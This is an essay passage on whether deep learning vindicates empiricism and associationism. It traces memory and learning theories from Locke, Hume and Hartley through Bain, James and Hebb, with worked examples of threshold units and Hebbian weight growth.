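This example supports Locke more than Hume, and Locke's theory of general ideas was not a theory of association. A network that maps many triangles into one region changes its description of each image until the differences between triangles matter less, without linking one idea to another. Hume's account of general words is associationist, since the name brings up an example and habit supplies the others, but the chair generator covers only part of it. The generator can produce examples, but Hume's account also requires a counterexample to a hasty conclusion to come to mind just when the thinker needs it.

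Hume's people also find that certain things resemble each other before they give them a common name, whereas Buckner's networks start with the names. People have already labelled the training photographs "chair" or "dog", and the network learns a measure of resemblance that fits the labels. At the start of the twentieth century, Edmund Husserl raised a difficulty for empiricist theories of abstraction. Things are alike in particular respects, so a mind that sorts them by likeness seems to need a grasp of the relevant respect already. The network avoids this difficulty because the people who wrote the labels supplied the relevant respect.

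Buckner says he wants to draw problems and insights from these philosophers without entering debates about how best to interpret them. That is a fair way to use old books, but it limits what the Locke example can show about anticipation. Locke described an idea that the understanding forms with effort, and he called it an imperfect thing in which parts of inconsistent ideas are put together. Buckner's region, by contrast, belongs to processing that nobody can observe by introspection. The phrase "all and none" fits the region well, but it would also fit many other theories in which a general idea is not a picture.

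Buckner's argument about the mind also depends on the premise that brains do something similar. The layout of convolutional networks goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1962 reported two types of cell in the visual cortex of cats. "Simple" cells responded to an edge at a particular place and angle, and "complex" cells tolerated changes in its position. Later work confirmed the two patterns of response but not the two patterns of wiring that Hubel and Wiesel had inferred from them, and the networks copy that inferred wiring. Networks also make mistakes that people do not. A little carefully chosen noise, almost invisible to a person, can make a network confidently mislabel a picture. In a 2018 study that DiCarlo co-authored, rhesus monkeys' responses predicted people's judgements of individual images better than the networks' responses did.

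Buckner replies that a model need not copy every detail. On his view, brains and networks share a general type of mechanism that alternates between detecting features and tolerating variation, and this is enough to explain how mammals sort natural images into categories. That seems reasonable for vision, but it is a much narrower claim than the one in his university's summary of the work, which reported that the networks suggest "human knowledge stems from experience" (University of Houston, 2018). Buckner leaves open whether convolution and pooling alone could discover properties such as number or logical validity.

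### Why Buckner brings in memory, imagination and attention

Buckner's book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) extends the argument from perception to the rest of the mind, where association alone no longer supports it. One reason is that Locke and Hume, who denied that we are born with ideas, accepted that we are born with abilities such as memory, imagination and reflection. Buckner calls this position "origin empiricism" because it concerns only where ideas come from. He contrasts it with behaviourism, the twentieth-century psychology that tried to do without inner faculties, which he considers an exception in the history of empiricism rather than its natural result.

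His other reason is that many advances in deep learning came when researchers added a component that did a job philosophers had assigned to a mental faculty, such as storing past episodes or selecting what to attend to. So each of his later chapters pairs a faculty with a philosopher and a type of network: memory with Ibn Sina, imagination with Hume, attention with William James and the transformer, and sympathy with Sophie de Grouchy. He expects a rational machine to need several such modules working together, each useful for many kinds of problem.

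Buckner also revises Hume's basic principle that simple ideas are copies of impressions, proposing instead that simple concepts derive from general-purpose *transformations* of impressions. He believes that Locke and Hume always had more than rote copying in mind. But in the section on abstract ideas, Hume says that ideas are "nothing but copies and representations" of impressions, and he uses this as a premise against Locke's triangle. That argument fails if ideas can be transformed impressions. The revised principle may well be the better theory, but it is hard to attribute to Hume.

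Historians also disagree about what Hume meant by faculties. Peter Millican reads the term as shorthand for more basic associative operations, and Locke warned against treating faculties as "so many distinct Agents". Buckner sides with Tamás Demeter, who argues that Hume meant to discover real faculties by observation, as an anatomist discovers organs. If Millican is right, Hume was closer to a pure associationist, and Buckner's architecture of separate modules is further from Hume's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless lists Buckner's book among the works that come close to pure associationism.

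### The objection from innate knowledge

Psychologists and philosophers who think that the mind starts out with a good deal of specific knowledge, known as nativists, have objected that successful networks are not really blank slates. The psychologist Gary Marcus puts the disagreement in a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. According to Marcus, an empiricist like Locke sets *k* and *r* to zero, keeps *a* as small as possible and leaves the rest to experience. Convolutional networks do not fit this description, because convolution builds in the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the image. Yann LeCun, one of the developers of these networks, described that assumption in 1989 as prior knowledge of the task. Marcus made a similar point about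 DeepMind's self-taught Go program, whose makers had called its method "tabula rasa", a blank slate. Its designers had supplied the procedure it used to search through possible moves and had adjusted parts of the network to the game.

Buckner answers that Marcus has described an empiricism that hardly anyone has held, because a mind with no structure would learn nothing. He thinks built-in structure counts against empiricism only if it is specific to one subject, such as an innate concept of kinship or a set of innate grammatical rules. Tolerance for shifts in position is compatible with empiricism because it helps with sounds, images and board positions alike, and so is a search procedure that works for many problems. He concedes that fitting the network's dimensions to Go is more suspect.

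This makes the dispute clearer, but it also makes empiricism easier to vindicate. Buckner admits that the positions now lie on a continuum, and that one referee could call "slightly nativist" what another calls "mostly empiricist". The success of convolutional networks counts against the view that recognising objects requires innate concepts of them, but not against moderate nativists, who posit only a few very general innate concepts such as object, agent and number. The tolerance for movement built into these networks is arguably a small step towards moderate nativism.

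### The objection from Hume's imagination

The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out a gap in Hume's theory. If someone associates bells with food, the idea of a bell brings up the idea of food. But the idea of a bell contains no record of the occasions on which bells and food came together, so the theory needs to explain how the mind knows which idea to produce next. Hume attributed this ability to the imagination. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accused him of "cheating", since an associationist has no right to such a faculty. Buckner replies that Hume denied innate ideas but never ruled out innate abilities.

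He also offers a mechanism, the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. After training, the first can turn an abstract representation into a realistic picture. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a philosopher's commentary from a panel on Buckner's book, objects that this addresses one use of the imagination, getting from the concept of a bell to a picture of one, but not Fodor's question of how the mind gets from a bell to food.

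The objection seems right about that kind of network, but neural networks in general offer an answer to Fodor. Their weights store the history of past pairings, so the activation that represents a bell does not have to. Hume had nothing corresponding to weights, so this answer goes beyond his theory.

Buckner also uses the imagination to explain new combinations. Hume wrote that we can imagine the New Jerusalem, a city with pavements of gold and walls of rubies, although we have never seen one. Buckner cites image generators like DALL-E as the most impressive artificial examples of this ability. Against this, the commentary cites several tests of models from the early 2020s. CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions, handled single descriptions such as "red cube" correctly more than 92% of the time. On new examples, it was right 31.4% of the time with two objects, such as "red cube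 and blue sphere", and never right on relations such as "cube behind cylinder". In another test, people judged whether 1,350 pictures made by DALL-E 2 matched their descriptions, which were of one thing acting on or placed near another. On average, they judged a picture to match its description only 22.2% of the time.

These figures show that early image generators lacked an ability that Hume took for granted in people. They only weakly support the commentary's conclusion that this kind of network cannot explain human imagination, because the models are now several years old and other training could change the result. The commentary's better argument is that an empiricist who uses a network to explain the human mind has to train it on something like human experience, and engineers who adjust the data until the network succeeds may no longer be able to compare it with the mind.

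### Vindication without much influence

Buckner mainly argues that deep learning vindicates empiricism, and associationism only secondarily. His argument relies on resemblances between the old theories and the new machines. Even Rothschild, who defends associationism more directly, holds that the architectures behind deep learning go far beyond anything the classical associationists imagined.

The evidence of influence is much weaker. The main structure of convolutional networks came from the anatomy of the cat's brain. Buckner says that the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima and his colleague Sei Miyake, who first built such a network, saw themselves as motivated by empiricism, and DeepMind's researchers borrowed the image of the blank slate. Fukushima and Miyake's view of themselves is some evidence that the empiricist tradition influenced their work, but it does not show that anyone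 took a design from Locke or Hume.

Buckner hopes that the history of philosophy will in turn help engineers. Bruce Rushing and Daniel Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, find this the weaker half of the book. They agree that machine learning can inform the philosophy of mind, though they wish Buckner had stated his theory as precisely as Marcus stated the opposing one, so that researchers could derive predictions from it. But they cannot tell which empiricist ideas an engineer ought to adopt. Ibn Sina, for example, described a mind that processes sensory information into increasingly abstract forms, and no machine-learning researcher would be surprised to hear that this is a good strategy. They suspect that such general lessons reached the field long ago through cognitive science, though they do not show how.

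## Hartley's vibrations and the idea of distributed memory

Hume wrote that the causes of association were mostly unknown. Ten years after Hume's *Treatise*, the English physician David Hartley proposed one in *Observations on Man, His Frame, His Duty, and His Expectations* (1749). He thought that tiny particles in the nerves and brain vibrate whenever we sense something. Repeated vibrations leave the brain with a tendency to produce fainter copies of them, and one of these copies can set off another. He took the idea of vibrations from Isaac Newton, who had suggested that a fine, elastic fluid in the pores of all bodies was responsible for sensation. He took association from Locke and from a clergyman named Gay, who thought that all our intellectual pleasures and pains came from it. On the difficult points, Hartley promised his readers only "hints and conjectures".

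### From vibrations to ideas

The usual view in Hartley's time was that nerves were hollow tubes through which animal spirits flowed. Hartley followed Newton in thinking that they were solid threads that carried vibrations to the white matter of the brain. The vibrations could differ in strength, frequency, place in the brain and the direction from which they arrived. Each kind of sensation had its own combination of the four.

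Hartley held that warmth and the pulse of the arteries keep the white matter vibrating gently, even before birth, in a natural state he calls *N*. When an object produces a different and stronger vibration, *A*, the brain does not return to *N* as soon as the object is gone, just as a sensation briefly outlasts its cause. The return takes longer with every repetition, until the brain settles in a new state, *a*. This is a miniature of *A*, with the same frequency, place and direction but much less strength. Hartley calls it a vibratiuncle, or little vibration, and it accompanies an idea as *A* accompanies a sensation. He compares the brain to a musical string, which drifts back towards its earlier tension after someone tightens or loosens it.

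Many objects affect the same part of the brain, and each leaves an effect in proportion to its strength and frequency. The white matter therefore always vibrates in a complicated mixture, from which one miniature vibration stands out at a time, as one instrument does in a concert. Which one stands out depends partly on the state of the nervous system at that moment and partly on association.

### How one idea calls up another

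Suppose that a child often hears the word "horse" while looking at a horse. The sound produces the vibration *A* in one part of the brain, the sight produces *B* in another, and each spreads and slightly alters the other. Hartley asks what will happen after a thousand such joint impressions if the child hears the word alone. The part of the brain that deals with sight has to vibrate somehow, because it is warm and because *A* spreads into it. He finds the answer by elimination:

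- The vibration cannot be the natural one, which experience has long since displaced.
- It cannot be the one that the sound by itself would have caused there, because *B* has always overridden that one and so it has left no tendency behind.
- It cannot be *B* at full strength, because that takes a real horse.

So it must be a miniature, most likely *b*, because *A* has come to tend towards *B*. The child therefore thinks of what a horse looks like.

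If *B* regularly follows *A* instead, the fading end of *A* gradually shifts towards *B*. *A* will then raise *b*, and *b* may raise *c*, but *B* will not raise *a*, because *A* did not follow *B*. That is why people can repeat a familiar sentence forwards but not backwards. Some of Hartley's associations therefore run in only one direction, unlike a simple pair such as salt and pepper.

He also gives a shorter argument, in which two vibrations that always occur together merge and leave a single compound trace, *a* + *b*. When *A* occurs alone, it brings back the whole trace, including the part that belongs to *B*. Even the idea of a single horse is a compound, because its head, neck, body, legs and tail have "stuck to each other in the fancy". In dreams, where such associations are weaker, the parts separate and form monsters. An associative memory network also recalls a whole pattern from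 part of it, though by calculation.

Hartley offers mathematicians one hint about the size of these effects. The power of one vibration to raise another is not simply proportional to its vividness. It follows a rule of this form:

efficacy ∝ vividnessⁿ, where *n* is less than 1

If *n* were ½, a vibration with a quarter of the vividness would still have half the efficacy. A faint idea can therefore raise the next one in a train of thought more easily than one might expect, although the train eventually breaks off. Hartley does not give a value for *n* or say how to measure vividness.

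Hartley wanted the law of association to stand "whatever becomes of that of vibrations". This was prudent, since nerves turned out to carry electrical signals rather than vibrations.

### Many memories in one place

Sometimes experience joins *A* with two sensations that belong to the same region of the brain. According to Hartley, their miniatures cannot both exist there in their distinct forms, so *A* raises "something intermediate between them". Simple ideas can also fuse into a complex idea that seems unrelated to any of them, as the colours of the spectrum combine into white.

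The philosopher John Sutton (1998), in *Philosophy and memory traces*, bases a claim of anticipation on this blending. He distinguishes local theories of memory, in which each memory has its own place, from distributed theories, in which each memory is spread over many parts and each part helps to hold many memories. Sutton traces distributed theories back to René Descartes.

In his posthumous *Treatise on Man*, Descartes described a machine with a human body, whose brain is a mesh of fibres. Animal spirits flow through the pores between the fibres, and perceiving an object makes them flow in a particular pattern. The flow bends the fibres, so that the spirits can later take up the same pattern more easily without the object. If the object later affects the senses only in part, the other pores in the pattern tend to open too. The brain stores the altered pores rather than the pattern itself.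 Sutton points out in *Distributed Memory, Coupling, and History* that Descartes saw no need for a separate fold of the brain for every memory, because "a single fold will do for all the things which resemble each other". His follower Nicolas Malebranche thought that so many traces in the same fibres could hardly avoid getting mixed up.

Some English readers objected strongly. Joseph Glanvill wrote that memories of this sort would cross and destroy one another and leave "nothing within us, but ataxy and disorder". The natural philosopher Robert Hooke proposed that each memory had its own position in a coil inside the brain. He estimated that a person would need room for 1,826,200 ideas over fifty years, or a hundred a day, and thought matter was finely divided enough to hold them all.

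Hartley did not share the alarm, and wanted his theory to explain errors of memory as well as accurate recall. A person who often tells a false story may come to believe it, because repetition binds its parts together as firmly as those of a real memory. He also remarked that people who describe the past in minute detail usually get some of it wrong. Networks that store many patterns in the same weights also blend them, and Sutton counts this tendency as evidence for such models of human memory.

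### How far the comparison with networks goes

Sutton attributes the same two-part abstract model to Descartes, Hartley and the connectionists. One part is a passing pattern of activity, which exists only while a person is perceiving or remembering something. The other is a lasting medium, which experience changes and which can produce the pattern again. Between one occasion and the next, a memory exists only as the medium's disposition to produce its pattern.

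| | Descartes | Hartley | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing pattern | Flow of animal spirits | Vibrations in the white matter | Activations of the units |
| Lasting medium | Pores between the brain's fibres | Tendencies of the white matter to vibrate in certain ways | Weights |
| What changes the medium | The flow bends the fibres | Repeated vibrations displace the natural ones | A learning rule adjusts the weights |
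| What many memories share | A fold of the brain | A region of the white matter | One set of weights |

Sutton himself compared animal spirits to networks, and cheerfully called the comparison "irresponsible anachronism". Most of it would also fit a footpath that becomes clearer with use. The old theories differ from the footpath in that many memories share one medium, can still be recalled separately and sometimes blend. In this respect they resemble networks more closely than anything in Aristotle, Locke or Hume does.

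These theories lack three features of present-day networks, however, the most serious being the mathematics. Sutton (2000) acknowledges in *Author's Response* that nobody tried to quantify the flow of spirits except some optimistic Newtonians early in the eighteenth century. Hartley's unknown exponent adds little. Without numbers, nobody could calculate how many memories a region can hold before they ruin one another, which is the problem Glanvill complained about. The designer of a network can test this limit directly.

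Descartes also did not separate the architecture of the brain from its weights. Engineers usually fix the connections before training sets the weights, whereas Descartes's pores serve as both. Sutton concedes the difference but thinks it minor, since it is unclear how real the distinction is in living brains. Hartley came a little closer to separating the two. He supposed that the texture of each brain region suits it from the start to the vibrations of its own sense, but he did not describe any particular connections within or between regions.

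The theories also lack a training target. In Hartley's account, a vibration leaves its mark on the brain because it occurred, and nothing compares what the brain produced with what it should have produced. Repeating a false story makes it as firm in memory as a true one. Hartley's theory describes learning from co-occurrence, so it has more in common with Hebb's rule than with gradient training.

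In his *Author's Response*, Sutton replied to three reviewers who had discussed his book in a symposium. One of them, Theo Meyering, raised the danger of present-centredness, which means reading old authors through the concerns of one's own time, and asked Sutton to say exactly what in the old theory corresponded to activations and weights. Sutton replied that the structural similarities were more than superficial. He matched the activations to the continuously varying direction, strength and consistency of the flow, and the weights to the fibres that the flow bends.

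But he did not claim a direct line of influence from Descartes to modern connectionists such as the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, because he thought the history was too messy and interrupted. He thought their theories resembled each other because they were trying to explain the same facts, such as blending, distortion and the difficulty of keeping one's memories in order. He also granted that shouting "Descartes the connectionist" is in a sense "historically empty", and that his reversal of the usual view of Descartes had an element of "corrective mischief".

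This claim is much more modest than Wang and Raj's and easier to defend, but its choice of facts is a weak point. Another reviewer, Catherine Wilson, thought that Sutton had exaggerated the fragility of memory, and he agreed. Memory also works well most of the time, and Sutton admits that this is harder to explain with distributed models than the errors are. Descartes and Hartley saw that traces could share a medium, but they had not worked out how a person still usually recalls the right one.

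Hartley's writing provides evidence of influence within the old tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley*, he wrote that his plan bore a "near relation" to those of Descartes and Leibniz, and that Descartes might have succeeded in his *Treatise on Man* with better facts. Sutton's book offers no such evidence for the later period, since it leaves out theories of memory between 1817 and the 1980s.

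### Reid's and Coleridge's objections

The Scottish dualist philosopher Thomas Reid rejected all theories of memory traces in his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He wrote that anatomists had dissected the brain countless times without finding the image of any object in it, and that a substance so soft and moist seemed unfit to retain one. He also asked why, if a trace were permanent, we would not remember the thing all the time. Sutton observes that this second objection works against a trace that is always fully present, like an inscription, but not against a disposition that needs the right cue to produce a memory.

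Reid's argument about recognition is harder to answer. He directed it at Locke, who had said that ideas are "actually nowhere" when we are not thinking of them. If so, remembering produces a new idea that resembles the old one. To know that it is a memory, the mind would have to compare it with the old idea, which it could do only if it already remembered that idea.

Hartley had rejected the comparison in advance. He wrote that supposing the soul inspects an old impression beside a new one is like supposing an eye within the eye to look at the pictures on the retina. He thought that we take something for a memory partly because its parts come to mind readily and are firmly connected, and that we can check it against known facts. This avoids Reid's circle, but it means, as Hartley accepted, that a false memory can feel exactly like a true one.

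Samuel Taylor Coleridge once admired Hartley so much that he named his first son after him. He had turned against the theory by 1817, when he published *Biographia Literaria* and credited Aristotle with founding associationism. He thought that saying a nerve has a disposition was almost as absurd as saying a weathercock has a habit of pointing east after a long spell of east wind. He was wrong on this point, because connections between nerve cells do change with use.

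He also posed a dilemma for Hartley's theory. If every idea has its own nerve, that nerve needs a connection to every other idea it might call up, and nothing explains why one of them comes to mind rather than another. If each nerve has several dispositions, nothing explains why a motion arriving from elsewhere produces one vibration rather than another. According to Sutton, Coleridge took this line of argument, without saying so, from a work Maass published in 1797.

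Sutton answers that the arriving motion is of a particular kind, and that this motion and the system's history together determine which vibration follows. That is right in principle, and in a network the answer is exact, because the weights and incoming activations together determine each unit's output. Hartley could say only that *A* comes to lean towards *B*, and the lack of mathematics weakens his theory more here than anywhere else.

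Coleridge's deeper worry was that association would leave the mind with nothing to do. He complained that if Hartley was right, Saint Paul's church had written *Biographia Literaria* as truly as he had. Hartley did explain the will by association. In his account, a baby first closes its hand automatically on a finger in its palm, then learns to do so at the sight of a toy, then at the words "take hold". After many such associations, a state of mind we call the will to grasp produces the movement.

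Hartley defines associated sensations as those whose impressions occur at the same instant or in directly successive instants, which is contiguity in time. Coleridge therefore read him correctly when he based this criticism on a "law of contiguity", although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that law Coleridge's own invention. Coleridge was less fair in treating the result as a mere replay of outward impressions, because in Hartley's account the traces in the brain alter one another and the outcome depends on the brain's whole state.

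The book kept its admirers despite these attacks. The chemist and Unitarian minister Joseph Priestley said he owed more to it than to any other book except the Bible, and Unitarians taught it in their academies. In the nineteenth century James Mill, his son John Stuart Mill and Alexander Bain credited Hartley as the precursor of their own association psychology, although the younger Mill thought the *Observations* was little more than a sketch. The last work to engage seriously with it, according to the encyclopedia, was William James's *Principles of Psychology* in 1890.

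## Bain, Spencer and James: Hebb's rule before Hebb

By the middle of the nineteenth century, physiologists had replaced Hartley's vibrations with currents that run through nerve cells and fibres. Associationist psychologists now had to explain how experience could redirect a current. Several arrived at much the same answer, that two parts of the brain become better connected when they are active together. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb gave this idea its best-known form in 1949, and engineers named a learning rule for neural networks after him.

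### Bain's neural groupings

Alexander Bain (1818–1903) was a weaver's son from Aberdeen. His radical views kept him from a permanent academic post in Scotland until 1860, when the University of Aberdeen made him professor of logic and rhetoric. Wade (2001), in *The Bains of psychology*, distinguishes him from a near-contemporary of the same name who invented an electric clock and a forerunner of the fax machine. Young, in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, treats Bain as the transition from psychology based on introspection to psychology based on experiments on the nervous system.

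Bain put forward his nerve model in *Mind and Body*, which authors date to either 1872 or 1873. Harper (2019), in *Alexander Bain's Mind and Body (1872)*, gives the earlier year, as does Bain's *Autobiography* (1904). But a few pages later in the *Autobiography*, Bain recalls that the final stages of the book took up the first months of 1873. The London edition is also dated 1873, so that is the better date.

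Bain thought that remembering an event sends the same currents through the brain as the event itself did, only weaker. He also thought that for each thing a person learns, the brain forms a particular grouping of nerve cells by growth at the junctions between them. Keeping these groupings separate is difficult because the same element turns up in many memories. In the *Autobiography* he explains that an element A may occur with B at one time and with C at another, and that the brain has to keep these combinations as distinct as they are in consciousness.

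His diagram solves this with three incoming fibres, *a*, *b* and *c*, and three cells, X, Y and Z, each of which responds to a different pair of fibres. Wang and Raj mistakenly give the pair *a* and *c* for both X and Z. If X responds to *a* and *c*, and Y to *b* and *c*, then Z presumably responds to the remaining pair, *a* and *b*.

In present-day terms, each connection could have a weight of 1 and each cell a threshold of 2. Bain did not use such numbers, but they show how the scheme works:

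| Active fibres | Sum at X | Sum at Y | Sum at Z | Cells that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* only | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| *a* and *c* | 2 | 1 | 1 | X |
| *b* and *c* | 1 | 2 | 1 | Y |
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 | 2 | Z |
| all three | 2 | 2 | 2 | X, Y and Z |

Each fibre belongs to two pairs, yet each pair has its own outcome. This scheme goes well beyond Hartley, who described vibrating regions of the brain but not how they were connected. It is close to the model neuron that McCulloch and Pitts published seventy years later, which adds up its inputs and fires if the sum reaches a threshold.

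Bain used a similar arrangement for differences of degree. Faint and strong sensations of the same kind arrive by the same fibre, so the fibre alone cannot distinguish them. But if X needs a weak current and Y a stronger one, a faint sensation sets off only X and a strong one sets off both, which turns the difference in strength into a difference in grouping.

Bain also explained how the connections form. He supposed that at first each circuit affects all the others indiscriminately. When two circuits are "independently made active at the same moment", a change in the cell substance between them produces "a strengthened connexion or diminished obstruction". From then on, a current in one of them affects the other strongly and the rest more weakly.

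Wang and Raj take this to mean that experience both strengthens and weakens connections, but the passage describes only strengthening. The other connections end up weaker by comparison, without necessarily losing any strength.

### Counting cells

Bain considered the arithmetic the chief novelty of the book. He estimated how many separate things a person can learn and compared that with the number of groupings the brain's cells and fibres could supply. The lecture slides for Carnegie Mellon University's *Lab Course in Deep Learning* (2016) give his estimate as 200,000 "acquisitions" and five billion connections, or 25,000 connections for each acquisition. They also give a figure of one million nerve cells, which is probably a slip for a thousand million, because a million would leave only five cells for each acquisition.

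By these numbers, the brain has plenty of room. Robert Hooke had made a similar calculation two centuries earlier for memories coiled up in the brain, and he too was satisfied with the result. But according to the Carnegie Mellon slides, by 1883 Bain worried that he had left out partly formed associations and the nerve cells that carry out learning and recall.

The demand could outgrow his estimate. A hundred elements make 4,950 possible pairs, and 633 make more than 200,000. A thousand make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million combinations of three. A person does not learn all of these, but a scheme that sets aside separate cells for each combination soon needs a very large number of cells. The last row of the table above shows the same problem on a small scale. The three cells do not give the combination of *a*, *b* and *c* its own outcome, so that combination would need a fourth cell.

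The slides also say that by the end of his life Bain had "recanted all his ideas!" This is an exaggeration. In the *Autobiography* he calls the hypothesis legitimate, and says only that the number of mental elements he had allowed for, though in the hundreds of thousands, was still inadequate. He doubted the count and therefore the practicality of the scheme, but he did not withdraw the idea that joint activity strengthens a connection, which does not depend on the count. A network that spreads each memory over shared connections can use the same learning rule without a separate set of cells for every memory.

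### Spencer's channels and James's law of neural habit

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer published *The Principles of Psychology* in 1855, the same year as Bain's *The Senses and the Intellect*. Its basic law of learning is the familiar one that when two mental states have occurred in succession, the return of the first brings some tendency for the second to follow. In the enlarged second edition, from the early 1870s, he gave the law a physical basis. A nervous discharge takes the line of least resistance and leaves that line slightly easier to pass. Repeated discharges turn a diffuse spread of excitement into definite channels, which join up into networks.

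Spencer also thought that parents pass these changes on to their offspring, so a newborn animal starts with connections formed by its ancestors' experience. Bain found this hypothesis useful but short of evidence. He had avoided the subject of evolution until the third edition of *The Emotions and the Will*, when he added a chapter on it.

Spencer's and Bain's networks differ in what strengthens a connection. In Spencer's, use alone is enough, just as walking along a footpath wears it in. In Bain's, two circuits must be active at the same moment, so strengthening depends on the relation between two events in a person's experience. Only a rule like Bain's can connect previously unrelated things.

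William James trained as a doctor and taught physiology at Harvard before he turned to psychology. His *Principles of Psychology* (1890) was a standard textbook for more than thirty years. In it he first states the law of contiguity as a psychological law about objects, that things we have experienced together tend to come to mind together. He then explains it by what he calls the law of neural habit. If two simple brain processes have happened at the same time, or one straight after the other, then whenever one of them recurs it "tends to propagate its excitement into the other". James thus attributed association to connections between brain processes, not to ideas attracting one another.

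James went on to say that the activity of any point in the cortex is the sum of the tendencies of all the other points to discharge into it. Each tendency is proportional to how often the two points have been active together and to how strongly the other point is currently excited. It also depends on the absence of a rival point that could draw the discharge away.

Suppose point P has been active ten times together with Q and four times together with R. If Q is now excited with a strength of 1 and R with a strength of 2, they contribute 10 × 1 and 4 × 2 to P, a total of 18 in arbitrary units. A unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs in the same way. In James's version, the weight is the number of times two points have been active together. This is probably the closest any nineteenth-century author came to writing down an artificial neuron, although James did it in words and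 did not calculate anything with it.

### From brain processes to synapses

James could not say exactly where in the brain the change takes place, because anatomists did not yet agree on how nerve cells were connected. The Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi believed nerve cells merged into a continuous net. In 1888 his Spanish rival Santiago Ramón y Cajal published drawings in which the branches of one cell ended against the next without joining it. In 1897 the English physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the word "synapse" for these points of contact. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* (Brown, Bligh and Garden, 2021) traces the theories of learning that developed around this discovery.

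The Italian psychiatrist Eugenio Tanzi suggested in 1893 that repeated activity makes the nerve cells along a path grow, which narrows the gaps between them and makes it easier for impulses to cross. Sigmund Freud, then still a neurologist, wrote in 1895 of "contact barriers" between cells, some of which come to let excitation pass easily while others still resist it. Both theories are closer to Spencer's channels than to Bain's rule, because in both, use alone opens the path. Tanzi's student Ernesto Lugaro later proposed that the association of ideas depends on nerve cells being active at the same time.

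In 1903 the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov described how the sight of food, or anything else that regularly accompanies food, comes to make a dog's mouth water. He proposed that the strongly excited brain centre for salivation attracts excitement from other active parts of the brain, opening a path from them to itself. He wrote that this path is fragile and tends to disappear unless the two stimuli keep occurring together. Bain and James did not mention such weakening in their rules.

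The fullest of these theories came from William McDougall, a British psychologist who had worked in Sherrington's laboratory in the 1890s. In 1898 he wrote that if a system of nerve cells A is active and another system B becomes active at the same time or just afterwards, excitement spreads from A to B. The route between them then stays more permeable, so later activity in A tends to spread to B "and conversely". He had evidence for placing this change at the junctions between cells. Experiments on excised tissue had shown that the junction between a nerve and a muscle tires sooner than either the nerve or the muscle, and drugs such as nicotine also seemed to act mainly on junctions. He later proposed that a chemical he called "neurin" acted at these junctions.

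Brown and colleagues summarise McDougall's idea as cells that fire together wiring together, and add that James had already made the same point in 1890. McDougall's contemporaries ignored the theory. He complained in 1930 that most of his papers from that period had "remained buried in their original depositories". By then psychologists knew him for his list of human instincts, his attacks on behaviourism and his research into telepathy, and this reputation probably did not encourage them to look up the papers.

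### Hebb's postulate

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), Hebb proposed that when a nerve cell A is close enough to another cell, B, to excite it, and "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" it, one or both cells grow or change chemically so that A becomes better at firing B. He built two larger structures on this proposal. A cell assembly is a set of cells so well connected that activity in one part sets off the rest and keeps circulating for a while after the stimulus has gone. A phase sequence is a series of assemblies that set each other off, and for Hebb it was the physical basis of a train of thought.

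The book appeared at a bad time for theories of this kind. Karl Lashley, Hebb's doctoral supervisor, had trained rats to run mazes and then removed parts of their cortex. How much they forgot depended on how much cortex he removed and hardly at all on which part. Lashley concluded that no single area held the memory, and he rejected the theory that learning changes synapses. Hebb's assemblies could explain Lashley's results without giving up that theory, because the cells of an assembly can be spread across many areas, and the rest can keep working when a few are lost.

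Hebb differs from James in three respects. James wrote about "brain-processes" of no particular size, while Hebb wrote about two cells and the connection between them. James did not specify the physical change, whereas Hebb attributed it to growth or metabolism, though he did not know which. (Bain, who proposed a change in the cell substance, had also been more specific than James.) The third difference matters most for the comparison with networks. James required only that two processes be active together or one after the other, but for Hebb this is not enough, because one cell must help fire the other.

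A few pages after the postulate, Hebb says more loosely that when two cells, or two systems of cells, are often active together, they tend to become "associated", so that activity in one makes activity in the other easier. This is almost exactly James's law, and Hebb introduces it with the words "The general idea is an old one".

### The formula and why the weights grow

Hebb stated his postulate in words. Later authors turned it into the formula already given:

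change in weight = rate × input activity × output activity

The rate is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Imagine a cell with two inputs. One is active at the sound of thunder and has a weight of 1, and the other is active at the sight of lightning and has a weight of 0. The cell's output is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight, and the rate is 0.1. During each storm both inputs have an activity of 1, so both weights rise by the same amount:

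| Storm | Output | Rise in each weight | Lightning weight afterwards | Thunder weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.120 | 0.220 | 1.220 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.144 | 0.364 | 1.364 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.173 | 0.537 | 1.537 |

Lightning alone had no effect on the cell before the first storm, but after three storms it produces an output of 0.364. The cell has formed an association by contiguity.

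As in the earlier example with a single input, the growth does not stop. Each storm adds a tenth of the current output to both weights, so the next output is 1.2 times as large, and by the fifty-first storm it is about 9,100. A lower rate only slows the growth. At a rate of 0.01, the output grows by 2% per storm and doubles about every 35.

In Bain's version of the rule, something outside the connection makes each circuit active. If thunder always sets the cell's output to 1, whatever the weights are, the lightning weight rises by 0.1 per storm. This growth is much slower but still has no limit, and the weight reaches 100 after a thousand storms. James's count of past occasions also grows without limit, since it never goes down.

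The formula also cannot correct a mistake. Activities in this example are never negative, so their product is never negative and no weight can fall. Suppose that after the third storm, lightning flashes without thunder. The lightning weight of 0.364 produces an output of 0.364, and the formula raises the weight by 0.036, to 0.400, so incorrectly predicting thunder strengthens the association. On the traditional view, encountering one thing without the other should weaken their association, and rules that use prediction error do this.

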